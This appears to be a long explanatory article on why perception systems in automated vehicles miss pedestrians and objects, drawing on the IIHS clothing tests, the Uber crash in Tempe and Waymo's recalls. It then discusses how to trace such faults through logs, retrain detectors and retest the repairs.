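| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The vision networks were nearly perfect on upright objects, but on rotated ones their accuracy was only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included poses that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong, and networks tend to share mistakes. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people's near-perfect score.

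The mistakes suggest that the networks relied on local details more than overall structure. They called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas most people recognised it from its overall structure even after 40 milliseconds. This resembles the reliance on texture that Geirhos and colleagues described, but Ollikka and colleagues did not vary texture and structure separately, so the explanation is tentative.

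Gemini's result shows that a model can come close to human performance on this task. It doesn't show why, and Ollikka and colleagues mention different training data as one possibility. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the more recent studies measure something else. They ask models to judge how an object or picture has turned, which is a different skill from naming it:

- For *RotBench* (2025), researchers asked models how far a picture had been rotated. All of them recognised upright pictures, but none could reliably distinguish a rotation of 90° from one of 270°.
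- *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports whether models can tell that one picture is a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the rotated copies of printed letters and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Models did better with photographs than with sketches.
- *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) covers 12 models. On average, they noticed whether an object had rotated 87.8% of the time, but estimated the approximate angle correctly only 40.5% of the time. People managed 88.9%, and guessing would give 33.3%.

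A model could recognise an overturned car without knowing how far it had rolled, so these results are weak evidence about missed objects. They do suggest that current models handle orientation less reliably than people. Vehicle detectors are usually much smaller than these models and must produce results within a fraction of a second, so Gemini's score is no reason to think they are reliable.

### The IIHS test of four outfits

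In January 2025, IIHS, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published a staged test of clothing with complete cars. Its researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from 2023, at 25 miles an hour towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed their path in the dark. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and black sweatpants
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
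- a highly reflective jacket with black sweatpants
- a white sweatshirt and white pants

The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends. The cars used their low beams, except in one additional test with high beams, black clothing and no road lighting. The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy. At 0%, the car didn't slow, and at 100% it stopped in time.

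| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
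| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Black clothing with and without strips is the closest to a counterfactual pair, because only the strips changed. Adding them cut the CX-5's speed reductions from 30%, 31% and 84% to zero. The CR-V's results are less clear. On an unlit road, it didn't slow for plain black clothing either, so the strips could not have made it worse. Their effect is visible mainly at 20 lux, where the speed reduction fell from 39% to zero.

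No outfit was best for every car, so a pedestrian can't choose one that works with every system. White clothing helped the CR-V a great deal on a lit road, but at 20 lux the CX-5 slowed far less for white than for black. The reflective jacket helped the CX-5 in darker conditions but kept the CR-V from braking at all.

Each figure probably comes from very few runs. IIHS reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%, which would fit 21 and 22 collisions in 25 runs, or about two runs per combination. The Forester's 82% may come from a single run, since a second run that ended in a full stop would have raised the average above 90%. So the difference between the CR-V's 95% and 62% for white clothing could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the results for the strips, because neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for them at any light level.

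IIHS says it is unclear why the two cars had trouble with the strips. David Kidd, the study's author, said the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". There are at least three possible explanations. Light reflected by the strips may have overexposed the camera image and broken the dummy into separate bright patches. The image may have been clear, but the detector may have been trained on too few examples of people in reflective clothing. Or the detector may have found the dummy, but software that runs after it to guard against false alarms may have suppressed braking.

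The test measured the speed of whole cars, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or prove a gap in the training data. Annotators could review the camera recordings to see whether the picture itself was at fault. If the detector had marked the dummy, the fault would lie in a later stage. Repeating the runs in daylight would also help, because the strips would have no headlight beam to reflect and should look much more like ordinary tape. If a car still failed to brake, the problem would probably be something other than glare.

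The study also doesn't test Koopman's yellow vest example. Its strips were arranged much like those on road workers' clothing, but they were on black fabric, and real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow. A detector that had learned to associate yellow with road signs could have passed every run.

The Forester stopped for the dummy in every run but one. This is evidence that the problem can be solved, since a system on sale in 2023 could handle the same strips under the same lights.

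### What one standard outfit leaves untested

In IIHS's standard test, both the adult and the child dummy wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Using the same outfit makes comparisons between cars fair, but a car can earn a high rating without being tested on people in shorts, skirts, parkas or reflective vests. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the institute's night-time evaluation. Carmakers also know what the dummy looks like and can tune their systems to it, much as researchers can tune a detector to one benchmark.

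Testing every outfit at every light level would soon become too expensive. A rating body could keep the standard outfit for the main score and add a few runs with a second outfit, drawn from a published list shortly before the test. Carmakers would then have a reason to prepare for the whole list. Because one car might get a harder outfit than another, the extra runs would work better as a pass-or-fail check than as part of a ranking.

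Clothing on the legs may become especially important from 2029, when the United States plans to require vehicles to brake for pedestrians in the dark. According to DVN, the camera will see only the pedestrian's legs in some of the tests, which use low beams and no street lighting. Dark trousers would then make the legs hard to see, whereas bare skin might reflect more light. Shorts could therefore cause misses by day but help the detector at night, so a test in one kind of light can't replace a test in the other.

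A speaker from Marelli, which makes headlamps, told the same meeting that detection algorithms mostly use the hands and face because these reflect more light. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, whose detectors' performance dropped much more when legs were hidden than when heads were. The speaker may have had night driving in mind, and different detectors may rely on different parts of the body. Testing detectors on pairs of pictures with the hands, face or legs covered and uncovered, in daylight and darkness, would help settle the question.

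Carmakers warn drivers about some kinds of clothing. CarAdvice's *AEB*, an undated article on an Australian car website, reproduces a Toyota owner's manual's list of pedestrians the system might not detect. The list includes people in oversized clothing such as a raincoat, people in white who look extremely bright, and people whose clothes are nearly the same colour or brightness as their surroundings. It also includes people who carry an umbrella or large baggage, bend forward or squat, or are shorter than one metre. CarAdvice says that most brands have similar lists, but it quotes only Toyota's.

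The list doesn't include bare legs or reflective strips. It gives no miss rates, and its entries may reflect legal caution as much as test results. For instance, Toyota lists white clothing, but the CR-V in the IIHS test did better with white than with black on a lit road. The warning about clothes that blend in has more support. In their 2025 search, Gannamaneni and colleagues repeatedly found clothing colour among the worst groups for two networks, one tested on a dataset with many night scenes and the other on rather grey streets.

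Drivers can do little with such a list except pay attention, because they can't choose what other people wear. Test engineers can use it to design tests, because almost every entry describes a pair of scenes to compare, such as a person in a raincoat or a fitted jacket, with an umbrella open or closed, or squatting or standing. If a company tests those pairs and publishes how often its system detects the person in one scene but not the other, buyers will know how much each warning matters.

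## Tracing a road incident to its cause and checking the repair

A clothing test can show that a detector tends to miss people in shorts, but not why a particular car hit a particular person. The detector may have found the person, and the software that acts on its output may have failed to brake. Labelling more summer footage wouldn't fix that, so investigators have to work out which part of the system failed before anyone chooses a repair.

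### Five questions for the logs

Most automated cars process a scene in stages. The sensors and the detector come first, then prediction software estimates where each object will go, and a planner decides how to steer and brake. Investigators can follow one object through these stages:

| Question | Evidence in the logs | Possible causes if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors register the object? | Camera frames, lidar points, radar returns, fault messages | Glare, dirt, darkness, a blind spot |
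| Did the detector report it? | Boxes and scores, including those below the threshold | Training gap, threshold set too high |
| Did the detector name the right class? | The class assigned at each moment | Training gap, classes that look alike |
| Did the software predict its path? | Predicted paths, stored positions and speeds | Training gap in prediction, lost tracking history |
| Did the planner respond in time? | Planned route, brake commands, messages to remote staff | Rules, braking limits, human error |

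Suppose a car drives into a truck lying on its side. If the truck is clearly visible in the camera frames but the detector missed it, a gap in the training data is a plausible cause. Investigators could test this by searching the training data for overturned trucks, then adding some and retraining the detector. If the detector detected the truck but a false-alarm filter discarded the detection, the detector's training data would be an unlikely cause.

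Without a vehicle's logs, experts can only guess why it failed to respond to something on the road. Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?* describes a Tesla that hit a deer without braking while in a driver-assistance mode. Two academics told the magazine that Tesla's networks may not have had enough training on deer from that angle. One added that a grey deer on grey pavement gives a camera little contrast. Dashcam footage isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

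Some newer systems use a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, an approach called end-to-end learning. These systems may not produce a separate list of objects or predicted paths, which makes the middle three questions much harder to answer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs:

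| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
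| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors and software detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or predicted she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or cyclist normally would.

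When the software predicted a collision, it was too late to prevent one with the braking that Uber permitted. Uber's design then delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and it did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

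Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. Under Uber's limits, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped. Ignoring processing delays, it could therefore have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, even with the wrong class.

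The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to a design that did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks. That explanation seems incomplete, because the same report describes how the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. The detector may also have been trained on too few examples of people pushing bicycles. Such a gap is plausible but has not been shown, since none of the NTSB's findings concern the training data. It would also explain only part of the crash.

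### Waymo's recalls and investigations

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A recall can simply inform the public of a software update, as Waymo (2024) explained about one of them. Many of the explanations below come from Waymo, which has an interest in how people understand the failures.

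| Case | What failed | Skewed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Path prediction | Plausible for prediction |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Unclear | Not shown |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and a rule about giving way | Contradicted as a cause of missed detection |
| Child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Still under investigation | Contradicted by Waymo's account |
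| Flooded road, April 2026 | Decision to stop | Contradicted as a cause of missed detection |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Memory of an instruction | Contradicted as a cause of missed detection |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Recognising the closure | Plausible, not shown |

In the pickup case, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup, which suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck. Waymo told the television station KERO that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. An unfamiliar orientation can also confuse image classifiers, as the laboratory pose tests found, but here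 the failure was in prediction. Whatever data Waymo used to build its prediction software may have lacked examples of vehicles being towed backwards.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days later. That left little time to record many similar trucks, though Waymo could have simulated them. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), a copy of NHTSA's recall summary, lists 444 affected cars and says that Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024.

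The pole recall covered 672 cars that could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object", according to another recall summary, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). The summary does not identify the stage that failed. Waymo updated both the driving software and the map, which suggests that the detector was not the whole problem. Poles are also so common that ordinary street footage probably includes them, although a pole in an unusual place could still differ from the training examples.

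NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains the school-bus recall much more fully. In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo also designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The report traces the fault to a software release dated August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. More training pictures of buses would not have removed this fault, because the car had already detected the bus and started to respond correctly.

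The Santa Monica case also gives little evidence of a perception failure. A Waymo car hit a child outside her school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a vehicle and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the starting speed and that she crossed quickly between queuing vehicles. The detection time comes only from Waymo. NHTSA is examining how the car should behave around schools, including its speed, which raises the question of whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

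Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that a car could detect standing water on a flooded road and slow down, but then fail to stop. This is a failure to respond properly to detected water, though too few examples of deep water in the training data could have made it hard for the software to judge which floods a car can cross.

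Waymo filed the latest two recalls on 19 November 2026. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese daily Tiền Phong, reports that both cover 4,488 cars. In one incident, a car correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the software did not retain the instruction, so the car drove on and collided with another vehicle.

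The other recall concerns 11 occasions when cars entered closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong reports that cars failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Of the Waymo cases, this one is the most plausibly explained by a gap in the detector's training data, and it fits Koopman's warning about training that avoids construction zones. But the published accounts don't establish whether the detector missed the cones or found them all and later software failed to work out that the lane was closed.

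### Repairs and their costs

If the logs and training data show a gap, the obvious repair is to record what is missing. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional built a search system, Omnitag, to find that data. More driving is therefore an expensive way to find rare events such as overturned trucks, but not common sights such as people in shorts.

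A team that already has a few examples can reweight them, which means multiplying their loss during training. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pedestrians wear shorts. Giving each of the 50 a weight of 20 makes them count as 1,000 people, or about 9% of the total. That is above the 5.4% at which the detector broke even in the earlier trouser calculation, but it may not be enough, because the team still has only 50 people and a large network can memorise them. Once it does, the error $y-p$ on those examples is close to zero, and multiplying it by 20 changes little. Reweighting also can't help if nobody in the data wears shorts.

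Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically. Instead of minimising the average loss, it looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta \mid g],$$

where $g$ runs over listed groups such as people in shorts and people in trousers. During training, the program raises the weight of whichever groups have a high loss. This requires a group label for every training example, so it can't protect a group that nobody has listed. It may also sacrifice some average accuracy, and wrong labels or a few very difficult pictures can dominate the training. The earlier Waterbirds experiments showed why memorisation matters here too.

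Engineers can instead retrain only the last layer, which takes less work. They leave the rest of the network unchanged and refit the final weights on a small, balanced set of examples. In the trouser calculation, this would replace the winter detector's penalty for missing trouser fabric with the much smaller all-season one. The method works only if the earlier layers already extract something useful, such as the shape of a head and shoulders. In detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, a new last layer also can't recover a person whose region the network never proposed.

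A team can create rare combinations with synthetic data instead of waiting for them to occur. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some of these but doubts it will be enough, because its output depends on the statistics of existing data. The team also has to check that the detector learns to recognise people in shorts rather than traces left by the image editing.

Lidar can help when a camera-based detector relies on a misleading colour. It measures shape and distance, so a green shirt doesn't make a person look like a bush in the same way. But lidar adds hardware to every car, and its detector also needs suitable training data. An extra sensor also doesn't fix faults in the software that acts on detections. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected the woman it hit in Tempe about 3.6 seconds before she became visible in the forward video.

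An independent braking system might have helped more. Volvo had fitted one to the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they give little indication of whether Volvo's detector would have recognised the woman. Keeping both systems on would also have required engineering work, because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

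The quickest repair is often to narrow the operational design domain. After the flood incident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps the same day. A company with a winter-trained detector could similarly suspend driverless service in warm weather until it had retrained and retested the detector. Such restrictions reduce service and can have gaps. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November 2026 to avoid closed lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Keeping cars off a road also stops them from recording the conditions that caused trouble there, so the company may need human drivers to collect the missing footage.

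### When retraining disappoints

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) found that additional training on bad weather soon stopped helping. Pettersen and Zhu tested four versions of a detector that finds cones for a driverless racing car. For each of 100 track images, they simulated fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects at increasing intensity, and recorded the intensity at which the detector's result first changed. A higher average means the detector withstands stronger effects.

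The original version's average score was 83.9%, which rose to 89.6% after training on synthetic weather and additional orange cones. Two further rounds of training, one of which used natural images of bad conditions, did not improve the average, which fell slightly. Results also varied widely by condition. Resistance to sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5% after the first round, but the best retrained version scored 69.7% in snow, compared with 72.4% for the original. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the network may have lost some of what it had learned, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

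The evidence for forgetting is weak. With only 100 images, small declines could be due to chance, and the snow results were odd because confidence dropped sharply at the lowest intensity and then recovered. The first round also changed both the weather and the number of orange cones. We can infer little about detecting people in shorts from cones on a racetrack, but the snow result is a good reason to check every condition separately after a repair.

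Waymo's experience with school buses is a more serious example. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company met the school district in Austin, Texas, in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The violations continued. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article, *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*. According to the rest of the article's title, the attempt didn't work, and Koopman uses it as evidence that training on a known edge case can fail.

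One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The immediate mistake was the worker's, so the incident doesn't show that retraining the detector is futile. Better training on light patterns might have made the question unnecessary.

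Waymo maintains that its cars have improved. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He pointed out that Austin had previously recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That total can't show who is safer unless we also know how often each group encountered a stopped bus. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

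The Austin counts are consistent with a partial repair but not a complete one. NHTSA cited 19 incidents by late November in an email, and Blad reports 23 by late January. After allowing for school holidays, the rate fell from roughly 1.4 a week to 0.7, though chance could explain some of the drop because the numbers are so small.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the repair. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* says that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair date. The repair may still have helped. If the count runs from mid-August 2025 to early November 2026, about 13 school weeks came before the repair and roughly 36 after it, so most incidents would have come afterwards even if the weekly number had fallen by 60%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)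 says that the total is hidden, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. It also reports Waymo's claim of no citations since March, but not every violation leads to a citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, because engineers can't easily tell which training data would change it. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that the same approach helps cars reason through new situations. Neither offers measurements, but both could be right, since a system might handle more new situations and still be hard to repair when it fails.

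### Retesting the repair

After retraining, a team needs to test the system on new examples of the failing group, from different people, streets and days than those used for the repair. The original incident should become a permanent test, but passing it proves little. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman in Tempe and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), but this was the company's own result for a crash it had already studied in detail. A stronger test would vary her speed and crossing angle, as Volvo did, and would also use other people with other bicycles.

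The number of people needed depends on the miss rate the team wants to rule out, as calculated earlier. The team should compare the old and new detectors at the same rate of false positives. Otherwise, the new detector could miss fewer people just because its confidence threshold is lower.

Regression tests check whether the repair has damaged anything else. Suppose the old detector misses 500 of 10,000 people in long trousers and the new one misses 490. This small net improvement can hide new failures. If the new detector finds 90 people whom the old one missed, it must also miss 80 whom the old one found. Someone should look at those 80. If 60 of them are wearing parkas, the summer repair has made the detector worse at finding people in winter clothing.

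The team should also repeat these tests after later updates. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared because a change to prediction interacted badly with an older rule about priority vehicles. Testing only the changed part could easily have missed it.

### Monitoring new seasons and places

Large fleets encounter rare failures quickly. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a once-in-a-million-miles failure would happen about twice a week. NHTSA judged from this mileage and its discussions with Waymo that similar incidents had probably occurred before the one it was investigating.

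Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the company widely installed the faulty release. Engineers identified the behaviour in October after noticing more such events, and Waymo finished installing its fix eight weeks after the first case. This is reasonably quick, but passing a stopped bus is conspicuous, and a camera on the bus can also record it. There may be no obvious trace when a detector misses a pedestrian who is in no danger.

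Engineers therefore need other signals, such as the distance at which the car first detects each pedestrian, which they can log and compare by month and temperature. If the typical distance drops sharply in the first warm week, the detector may be slower to recognize people in summer clothing, even though it eventually detects everyone. Engineers can also look for objects that lidar registers but the camera detector misses, or objects whose classification keeps changing, as happened in Tempe. People still need to review a random sample of footage, because all of these signals can miss a person whom no part of the software reports.

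The schedule should follow changes in the world as well as in the software. A company expanding from Phoenix to Chicago in October would need to test perception on parkas and bare trees within weeks, and on summer clothing again in spring. It should compare the new area's footage with its training data before removing the safety drivers, then keep measuring miss rates for each season, because a clean record from a mild autumn doesn't show how the system will perform in January.

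### Remote assistance

Koopman doubts that training can cover every edge case, so he regards remote human assistants as essential to safety. People can often use common sense in situations they have never encountered. He thinks companies should treat remote assistance as part of the driving system, with suitable training, qualifications and monitoring, rather than as optional advice.

Koopman sets four conditions. The car must request help when it needs it. The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the request. There must be enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants acceptably rare. In the Austin incident, the car met the first condition by stopping and requesting help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Koopman points out that a car that has asked a person because its own software is unsure has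 little basis for rejecting the reply.

Remote assistance must also handle many requests at once. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same time, with 50 assistants on duty and each request taking 30 seconds, the last car would wait ten minutes for its request to be resolved.

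The main weakness for a detector with a seasonal gap is that the car may never request help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as Koopman notes, and detecting this reliably is an unsolved problem. The winter detector from the trouser calculation, for example, would treat an upright person in shorts as background, and the car would drive on. During a heatwave, cars could therefore miss many pedestrians without requesting help more often.

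Remote assistance may also be too slow. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, but in the Tempe crash, less than six seconds passed between the software first detecting the woman and the car hitting her. Remote assistance suits a car that has already stopped and can wait. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the car has to slow down by itself. It could do so, for example, when its lidar detects an upright object that the camera detector can't identify.
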